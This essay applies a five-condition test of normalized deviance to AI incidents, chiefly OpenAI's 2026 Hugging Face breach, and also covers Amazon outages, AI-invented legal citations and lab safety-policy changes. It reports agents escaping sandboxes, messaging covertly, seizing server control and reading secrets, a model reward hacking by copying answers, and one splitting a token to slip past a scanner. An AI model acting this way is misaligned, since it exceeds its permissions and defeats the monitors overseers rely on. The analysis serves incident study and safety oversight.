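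A company that tracks how often people review AI-assisted code also has to check whether the mix of contributors has changed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human review of pull requests without detectable AI use stayed near 80 percent, and the rate for those with AI use typically differed by 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have had more to do with who used AI than with how reviewers treated the code.

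Among contributors whom that study calls "fleet operators", the review rate dropped below 30 percent, but the decline was much smaller than this raw figure suggests. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it fell only to a median of 40 percent when the analysis followed a fixed set of active repositories.

The company that He and colleagues studied does not appear to have normalized a deviance. Its baseline in practice was human review, since people had reviewed 89 percent of pull requests. Late in the period, it began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which somebody must have allowed. But the apparent reason was a shortage of reviewers. The fourth of the five conditions is missing, because the study doesn't show managers judging that less review was safe because nothing had gone wrong. The company would meet this condition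 if managers later cited the flat revert rate as their reason for removing more human review.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026 are a more public test, but the company and the press disagree about what happened. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked a December 2025 interruption at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, to an AI agent. According to The Stack, a senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that there had been two outages that were "small but entirely foreseeable".

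Amazon blamed user error. An engineer had been using broader access permissions than expected, and the company argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also denied that the second outage had happened.

In its statement, Amazon reported "no impact" but also announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It said it added them to learn from the event, even though the impact was small. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered an agent's access.

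In March, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, including a roughly six-hour outage that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the press reports that followed. According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store.

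Amazon replied that the incidents were unrelated to each other and that none involved AI-written code. Only one involved an AI tool, and in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The company said it had updated its guidance. It also denied introducing a new approval rule for engineers who use AI, although *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note in which Treadwell required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

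Outsiders can't settle the dispute over causes. *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* cites a report in The Register, a technology news site, that Amazon stood by an earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools. Amazon provided no data to check this. A useful test would compare the number of severe incidents per 10,000 changes with and without AI help, for changes of similar size and importance. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, and Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* compared the company's response to "firing the lifeguards and then blaming the swimmers for drowning". The cuts mean that even this test would need care, because a team that has lost experienced colleagues may make more mistakes with any tool.

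The five conditions don't depend on whether AI caused the outages. They ask how Amazon judged earlier breaches of its own standards:

- **A standard.** AWS had one for access, since Amazon says the engineer's permissions were broader than expected. For the use of generative AI in the store, Treadwell's reported note suggests that the standard was still incomplete.
- **A breach that somebody noticed.** Amazon investigated the December event, so it knew about the excessive permissions by then. The public accounts don't establish whether anyone knew before the outage.
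- **Acceptance by someone with authority.** The evidence mostly points the other way, because Amazon added peer review after December and new guidance after March. If a manager had earlier approved of letting agents fix problems without intervention, that would count, but the employee's remark doesn't say so.
- **A harmless outcome as the reason.** Amazon used the small impact to play down the press coverage, but it explicitly did not use it as a reason to do nothing.
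- **A new baseline.** No public document shows a later review citing the December event as proof that wide permissions were safe.

This record does not establish normalization of deviance. The six-hour outage was also an accident that did real damage, rather than a near miss that people could explain away.

The deleted reference deserves more attention than the argument about who wrote the code. If the original version was right, deleting the reference hid a pattern from the people at the meeting, much as cutting an 18-page briefing to one page hid one from NASA's senior reviewers. If Amazon is right that AI played a part in only one incident, the deletion corrected a mistake. The edit history and the list of incidents since the third quarter would show which happened.

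Even by Amazon's own account, a single mistake twice spread further than intended. In December, one role had more permissions than it should have. In March, the company's systems let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". A third such event would be a reason to ask whether the repairs after the first two had worked.

Peer review is a sensible response only if the peers have time to read what they approve, which the company in He and colleagues' study could not guarantee. Pressure to use AI also matters. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that Amazon has revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use, which could make it easier for an engineer to reject an AI tool's advice. The same article describes an AWS team that took a new AI model from concept to public release in less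 than a week, so the pressure for speed remains.

### Checks that leave no record

A company may depend on checks that it doesn't record. The software engineer Allspaw (2026) illustrates this with several plausible constructed scenarios in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*. In one, employees use a language model to draft messages to customers about outages. They learn which mistakes it tends to make and keep a mental list of things to correct. After a run of messages without major problems, their lists get shorter and they edit less, until a message promises customers something inaccurate. Management then concludes that the employees should have proofread more carefully.

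This illustration isn't data, but it describes one way drift can go unrecorded. Nobody wrote down the mental lists, so they can shrink without anyone having to sign an exception. The company could still compare each draft with the message it sent. If employees used to change 30 percent of the text and now change 5 percent, either the drafts have improved or the employees have stopped reading them closely. An experienced editor could find out which by checking 50 recent drafts for errors without seeing the final versions.

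### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers face a similar problem when they use language models for research, because a model can invent court decisions that look real. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers said they could not find these decisions, and the judge ordered copies. The plaintiff's lawyers then filed supposed texts of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two of the lawyers and their firm, and faulted them especially for standing by the citations after others had questioned them.

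The lawyers repeated the error after a warning, but within a single case. Lawyers have a clear duty to check what they cite, and the opposing side pointed out the breach, so the first two of the five conditions hold, but the other three do not. The lawyers were already in trouble when they defended the citations, so they could hardly have reasoned that false citations had proved harmless. Their conduct is better described as carelessness followed by a refusal to admit the mistake than as normalization. The case also can't show whether a firm that has paid a penalty returns to the same habit in its next case.

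An investigator could not answer that question from a rising total of such filings either, since each could come from a different firm making the mistake for the first time. The investigator would have to group the filings by firm, find the date of each firm's first warning and count the filings that came after it. A second invented citation is strong evidence that the warning changed little if the firm has three lawyers, but weaker evidence if it has 1,000, because the second lawyer may never have heard about the first case. If the firm responded to the warning by requiring someone to look up every citation and one lawyer skipped the step, the lapse was that lawyer's own, unless partners knew of it and let it continue.

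Penalties are poor evidence of normalization because they make the harm obvious. A law firm is more likely to start tolerating errors when a legal assistant finds a court decision that the AI invented and deletes it from the draft an hour before the deadline. The brief is accurate, the client wins and no judge learns of the mistake. If this happens five times in a year and the partners conclude that somebody always catches these mistakes, they may stop paying for a separate check of citations. The only record of how often the firm had depended on that assistant would be in its own drafts.

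## How OpenAI handled the warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published an unusually detailed account of one serious failure. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

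People at OpenAI noticed something wrong at least three times in the seven weeks before the breach. In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI dated these warnings and described some of its responses. An investigator can use such a record to reconstruct each decision by asking what people observed, who knew about it, what they decided, and what assumptions the next decision relied on.

### Who wrote the record

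Nearly everything the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also investigated, but they studied how the agents behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI set the investigation period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the researchers reviewed dated from July 7 or later. Their review did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation, so they can't confirm what anyone at OpenAI saw in May.

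The investigators disclosed other limits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its findings.

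OpenAI released its account in stages. It acknowledged the breach on July 21. At a security conference in August, it described earlier break-ins, which Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) covered. The full report followed three weeks later. Anyone reconstructing the case in July would therefore have started the timeline too late. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* relayed a Reuters timeline that dated the first escape attempts to July 9, six weeks after an OpenAI team had seen agents on the internet.

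The law may not have required OpenAI to publish any of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking.

### The decisions in order

The last column of this table is an inference from what OpenAI did next, because the company has published almost none of its reasons.

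| Date | What people saw | Who knew | What they decided | What the next step took for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board; agents on the internet against the rules | An internal team | Unknown; the work continued | The agents were isolated enough to keep running |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network and using the message board | On-call responders | They advised that the evaluation need not stop | The activity would stay inside the research network |
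| July 5–7 | Agents had administrator control of a shared server | Incident responders and their leaders | They rebuilt the server; evaluations resumed | The repairs had solved the problem |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | Anyone who read the announcement | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected | OpenAI was a possible victim |
| July 19–20 | Unusual use of internal credentials | Responders, then top executives | They stopped the evaluation and blocked it | The sandbox could no longer be trusted |

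The message board was on a server that OpenAI provided so that agents could install software. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not identified the team or said whether its members told anyone else. The Next Web's statement that OpenAI "knew" in late May does not address whether anyone with the power to stop the runs knew.

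An investigator should also leave out events that OpenAI apparently learned of only afterwards. Agents first wrote a file to the server on April 20, and on May 26 they created a private dataset on Hugging Face's own platform. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its staff knew of either event at the time, though both look like obvious warnings now.

### The alert of June 27

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. They advised that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

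The agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and they kept it until July 5. The June responders seem to have missed this, since OpenAI mentions finding the evidence only in July. Condemning their advice because of what happened at Hugging Face two weeks later would be outcome bias. But a reviewer who knew only what the responders knew would still have cause for concern, because OpenAI was testing these agents for their ability to hack, and the agents had broken their isolation both by communicating with each other and by moving through the network.

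An evaluation of hacking skill naturally produces traffic that looks like hacking, so the responders could reasonably have seen an alert about it as routine. They may also have believed that nothing could leave the research network. The incident ticket would probably show whether they believed this.

The June alert and the May team's observation are both missing from the table of key events in OpenAI's technical report and from the 16-event timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day. A reader who relied on these lists would think that nobody at OpenAI noticed anything until the server failed in July. The omission may be innocent, since both lists mostly cover what the agents did, but both also include the alert of July 19. Investigators should therefore compare a company's timeline with the full text.

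The two documents also differ on how far OpenAI was at fault. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the companion post, it wrote that they "should have", which concedes that the response fell short, not only that a better one was possible.

### Two days of repairs

Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. Responders investigating the next day found an unauthorized account and other signs that agents had taken administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. About five and a half hours after opening the incident, they had a rebuilt server running with the known weaknesses blocked. OpenAI also reported the flaw to the software's developer.

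This was a serious response, and people who had come to see break-ins as normal would probably have done less. But the evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8.

OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or understand what the agents' communication meant. They therefore seem to have treated the break-in as a flaw in one server. If they had known that agents had been exchanging messages and getting onto the internet since May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would look for another flaw. Mulloy had similarly treated the nozzle joint problem of April 1985 as isolated, although correcting the leak test did not show that the other joints were safe.

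Nobody at OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

That response was slow, but it was stricter than the one in June. The responders began to stop the runs before July 20, when OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face. The activity on July 19 was also more alarming than the activity in June, so comparing the two decisions shows only roughly how the responders' standards changed. Still, drift would normally make people more tolerant of each new escape, and the responders became less tolerant.

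### What the training rewarded

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the models. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour an automated score rewards. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied the answer and received the reward.

OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-scope behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. It says the rewards may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its evaluations. The company had tried to fix faulty tasks but could not catch them all. It also notes that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut.

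This isn't normalization of deviance, because no person looked at the behaviour and approved it. But it does suggest that the decision to continue after the May warning caused hidden harm. OpenAI was training that model while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. Each further week of training may have made the model more inclined to look for such openings, much as NASA's higher leak-test pressure produced more of the damage that engineers were learning to accept.

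A few quiet weeks in June would also have been poor evidence of safety, because the model was changing throughout and, according to OpenAI's findings, changing for the worse.

### What unnamed employees told reporters

News organizations have reported earlier warnings at OpenAI, mostly from people who would not give their names:

| Claim | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An agent left notes on how to get around OpenAI's restrictions | Reuters | Three unnamed people |
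| In earlier tests, monitoring systems had been disconnected | Reuters | One unnamed person |
| OpenAI runs many evaluations at once | Reuters | Four unnamed people |
| Models had left sandboxes before, and staff always tried to patch the holes | TIME | One unnamed employee |
| Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the executives told them that tests had to move fast | The New York Times | Two unnamed employees, and messages the newspaper saw |

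The essay *An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment* quotes the Reuters passage on the notes and the disconnected monitoring. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that its reports contained "several inaccuracies" but, according to The Decoder, gave no examples when asked. The story about the notes has since become more plausible because OpenAI has confirmed that agents left each other messages in its systems. The claim about disconnected monitoring still depends on one person's account.

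An OpenAI employee told TIME that "we always try to patch them" and that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do, which is the closest anyone at OpenAI has come to describing a habit. People who expect escapes and patch each one may stop seeing an escape as a reason to halt the work, as the shuttle engineers came to expect damage after every flight. But patching a hole is also an attempt to restore the standard. A record of every escape would be more informative than the remark if it showed whether staff had only patched the hole or had also stopped the run. A growing share of escapes that were only patched would point to drift.

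The New York Times report has better support because its reporters saw messages from the employees. According to its opening paragraphs, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

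If this account is accurate, it is direct evidence of production pressure. Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, sees it as greed. The account is weaker evidence of normalization, because the executives' reported reason was the release date. It would be stronger evidence if they had answered that earlier tests with the same monitoring had done no harm. The warning also came months before the breach, so it can't explain what the on-call staff decided on June 27.

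Some of the evidence comes from a named source. The Stack describes a public talk on July 1 by Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, on how the company builds its sandboxes. He warned that a model might try to take control of a machine out of overzealous helpfulness, and he insisted that security had to come before performance. He gave the talk four days after on-call staff had let the evaluation continue despite such behaviour. The Stack also quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received a warning, after models escaped in earlier tests, that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident.

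### The model that OpenAI did pause

On July 20, the day it connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had previously paused a different deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a very long time and that some staff were using internally under monitoring.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The public benchmark's instructions called for posting results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way around its sandbox and posted its results there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

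In another case, a security scanner detected a login token and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together later, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model, even though neither event seems to have done much damage. A company that had grown used to escapes could easily have patched the sandbox and continued. OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after this replay.

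This is nearly the reverse of normalization. A breach that did little harm led to a stop, and OpenAI gathered evidence that could have counted against resuming. It has not published how many situations it replayed or what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, so outsiders can't tell how strong that evidence was.

One of the missed actions that OpenAI calls minor was a command the model issued to kill every process it could on the machine it was using. The command timed out and never ran. The rating may be right, because the damage would have stayed on that machine. But if the raters called the action minor because nothing happened, they ignored the harm it could have done.

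OpenAI published the blog post the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and The Decoder wrongly gave that date as the day OpenAI stopped this deployment. The model had already been back in use for several weeks by then, so the pause almost certainly came before the July 5 response and may have overlapped with the warnings of May and June.

OpenAI would probably not have paused a model over a sandbox escape if everyone there had regarded such escapes as normal, so the pause counts against the idea that the whole company had drifted. But it also shows that some people there already knew how persistently a model could search for a way out. That knowledge would have been useful to the on-call staff on June 27 and to the leaders on July 5.

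Monitoring may account for part of the difference. OpenAI was watching the long-running model closely because employees were using it for their work. It had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on the evaluations that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

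### How the case fares against the five conditions

OpenAI clearly had a standard for its agents. It called their internet access "disallowed", and it had not enabled communication between them in many of these runs. NASA also had a written definition of a launch constraint, but OpenAI may not have had a similar standard for staff responding to warnings. After the breach, it promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that in June no firm rule required staff to stop an evaluation whose agents had left their limits.

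The second condition is also met, because people noticed breaches in May, June and July.

It is only partly established that someone with authority accepted the deviation. The on-call staff judged that the evaluation could continue, but that isn't the same as ruling that agents may communicate in secret. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the staff could have stopped the run themselves or would have had to persuade someone else. Whoever let evaluations resume on July 7 apparently did so because they thought the problem was fixed.

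The fourth condition is that a harmless outcome was the reason for continuing, and nothing published shows that it was. The on-call staff may have thought that nothing bad had come of such activity before. They may equally have trusted the network's outer defences, mistaken the scan for part of the test, or wanted to avoid delaying a release. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* fairly describes OpenAI as having missed warning signs and failed to act on them, but any of these reasons could explain the failure to act.

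The fifth condition requires that the earlier judgement became the baseline for the next one. The evidence suggests that this didn't happen with the leaders who handled the July 5 incident. They tightened the controls, and if they didn't know that the message board existed, they can't have relied on earlier tolerance of it.

Structural secrecy, by contrast, is well supported. One team knew about the message board in May and responders knew about it on June 27, but according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge still did not know it existed on July 5. NASA's top administrators at least knew that erosion happened. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the breach.

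That account needs some caution because ignorance is less damaging to OpenAI's leaders than indifference. An email showing that one of them had read about the message board in June would weaken the case for structural secrecy and strengthen the case for normalization. Normalization could also have occurred among lower-level staff who had seen many escapes and stopped reporting them, though the only hint of this so far is the remark to TIME.

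### What California's lawsuit could bring out

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The two accusations differ because people can ignore a sign only if they have seen it.

The *Los Angeles Times* article "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public" (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. If OpenAI's managers foresaw the attack and carried on, they would have been taking a conscious risk rather than normalizing deviance.

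The number of incidents may matter more. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the cases. According to the complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI had made 27 of them public. The article also cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations.

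A total of 80 incidents is little evidence for or against drift by itself, since it could reflect careless testing or a company that records even small escapes. An investigator who had the date of each incident and the response to it could check whether OpenAI became slower to stop its agents as harmless escapes accumulated. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected an escape within minutes on September 20, after the breach, but the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. OpenAI then paused other work with its most capable models, so even if the allegation is true, the company responded slowly but did not treat the escape as acceptable.

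OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it is a poor defence against a charge of drift. If every laboratory's agents escape, people may treat escapes as an ordinary part of testing, and companies then follow the industry's practice instead of their own standards.

The most useful document to come out of the lawsuit would probably be the June 27 ticket. If the on-call staff wrote that agents had done this before without causing trouble, that decision would meet the fourth condition. If they wrote that the agents could not get out of the research network, they were wrong about the network, and it would be more useful to ask who had last tested it.

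## When a relaxed rule reflects learning and when it reflects drift

Incident tickets are usually private, but AI laboratories publish their safety policies and revise them often. A company may loosen a policy because it has learned that the old rule was needlessly strict, or because it has drifted. Barkett and colleagues suggest telling these apart by checking what preceded each revision. Rule changes should follow new safety information, such as a test result or an incident, if the company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is normalizing deviance.

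Barkett and colleagues also predict how the wording would change. A company that is learning would qualify or strengthen the capability thresholds that trigger its precautions. A company that is drifting would make its procedures more permissive over time and keep clauses that let it adjust to competitors.

### Applying the test

Suppose the furniture maker's finance director raises the agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $20,000. The change looks like learning if she has just tested the agent on 3,000 old invoices in that range, and like drift if a competitor has just announced that it halved its accounts department. If both happened that week, the timing doesn't show which it was, and an investigator would have to ask whether she would have kept the old limit if the test had gone badly.

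For a laboratory, the investigator lists every revision, whether it tightened or loosened the rules, the reason the company gave, and the safety findings and rival releases from roughly the previous 30 days. One document can tighten some rules and loosen others, so the investigator has to judge each clause separately. Whoever judges the clauses should not see the list of findings and releases, because knowing that a rival had just released a model could make ambiguous wording look permissive.

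Rivals release models so often that timing alone is weak evidence that a release led a company to loosen a rule. If rivals released 12 major models a year at random times, 63 percent of all dates would fall within 30 days after a release. With 24 models, 86 percent would. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before OpenAI revised its main safety policy in April 2025, but a revision on almost any other date could also have come soon after a release. The investigator therefore needs to check whether the dates on which rules were loosened fall soon after releases more often than other dates do.

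### OpenAI's clause on competitors

That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger of this severity, and one with "Critical" capability could create a new kind.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the release rigorously. It would also have to judge that lowering the safeguards did not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

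A sensible argument for this clause is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if attackers can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standard. If a rival's protection rates 2 on a scale of 10, a company at 8 could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met, and any one company can plausibly say that it adds little to the risk.

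Barkett and colleagues would count this clause towards drift, but the rest of the revision is mixed. OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger and introduced reports on whether its safeguards work. It also moved persuasion out of the framework and gave safety drills a lower priority. Its reasons included more capable models, more frequent releases, more competing laboratories and a year of experience. One coder could read "more frequent releases" as a technical reason for automating tests, and another as production pressure.

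OpenAI warned in a footnote that new kinds of risk may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. It did not argue that its past releases had proved harmless, and its warning is nearly the opposite of reasoning from a clean record.

A company can also become more lenient without revising its rules. Mulloy did not rewrite Marshall's definition of a launch constraint, but he took it to require much less than it did. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by "holistic judgment", so it could become more lenient while the threshold stayed the same. The revision history would not show this change, so an investigator would need to compare decisions on several models with similar test results.

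### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally defined capability levels and the precautions each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment.

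In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had taught it about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. An executive cited competition, telling TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company would rather respond flexibly than bind itself in advance.

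This reasoning is flawed because a pledge to pause is most useful when rivals are ahead and pausing is expensive, the circumstances the executive cited for giving it up. Ulysses likewise had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the pledge as the core of the policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic more broadly. He thinks that its race to build superintelligence draws others into the same race, despite its hope to lead by example, and that even its best safety practices are "woefully inadequate".

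Anthropic can answer that a pledge it would break under pressure protects nobody. The new version also has sections on publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. In one such report, in August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters had missed contractors' conversations for eleven months. A company that only wanted fewer constraints would have had little reason to set up a way of publishing its own failures.

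Judged by the five conditions, dropping the pledge looks more like calculated risk-taking than normalization. The executive's reported reason was that rivals were advancing, and nobody is on record as saying that earlier breaches had done no harm. Barkett and colleagues' test can't distinguish between the two, because a company that knowingly accepts more danger to keep up with rivals would also change its rules after competitive events. At best, the test detects pressure on the rules, and an investigator still has to find out whether the people who gave way thought the danger had gone.

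### The disputed end of the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The company had called the change part of a "streamlining" process, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). A spokesperson then denied the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story at the time of that update.

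OpenAI and The Next Web disagree less than this suggests. Both say that senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks separately. OpenAI adds that these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, while The Next Web emphasizes that no single team has a full view of the risks any more.

The test is inconclusive here because a safety event and commercial pressure coincided. The change came a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach, while OpenAI was preparing to go public. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annual revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's had risen from $24 billion to about $40 billion by August.

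It is also unclear whether dividing a central team's work among more groups would help or hurt. Warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and forgotten, and The Next Web grants that specialists who work beside the engineers may get more done. But the Hugging Face case went badly partly because one group knew about the agents' message board and the responsible leaders did not. Having more groups could make that failure more likely.

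Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a separate Safety Advisory Group was responsible for deciding whether a model had become critically dangerous, though OpenAI's leadership had the final say and could act without the group. The Next Web therefore goes too far in saying that the old team "owned" that decision. Unless OpenAI had since changed these rules, the reorganization altered who did the analysis but not who decided. An investigator could compare how long worrying test results took to reach the advisory group before and after July.

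Secondary sources can add errors. ETV Bharat first reported that OpenAI had shut the team down, then changed its headline the next day to report the denial. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, states the dissolution as fact and leaves out the denial. Anyone who built a dataset from such entries would record a disputed loosening as a clear one.

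### The pauses and the shelved model

Both companies became stricter after the summer's incidents. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks and was introducing new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its tighter safeguards to the Hugging Face breach and to preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

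Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These decisions followed safety information, so they count as learning under the test. They are still weak evidence against earlier drift, because a public accident will make almost any organization stop. NASA stopped flying the shuttle after Challenger, but that did not show its standards had been sound in 1985.

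The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters, citing a late-September Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed on November 18, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that it had held the model back. No reported accident with this model forced the decision, so OpenAI seems to have given up a release over a warning, before any harm occurred. However, regulators and reporters were watching OpenAI closely that autumn, and its decisions under less scrutiny would be more informative.

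Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI also began rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself after Astra came close to the Critical threshold. The timing fits Mowshowitz's prediction that a laboratory would change an inconvenient threshold, but OpenAI had said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The old text also required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it could hardly specify them without writing something new.

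The order of events would settle which explanation is right. If OpenAI specified and tested the safeguards before continuing, it followed its own rule. If it continued first and then wrote a rule that allowed this, the revision would be evidence of drift, even if the new text were longer and stricter in other respects.

An investigator can also learn more from permanent rules than from temporary pauses. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it has ended live internet access in frontier training. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the company also monitors all of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations. This monitoring corrects a known gap, because OpenAI had not run its reasoning monitors on the evaluations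 that led to the July breach.

When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. The result is encouraging but easy to overrate, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. The September incident was a fairer test because it was new, and the system flagged that breach within 15 minutes.

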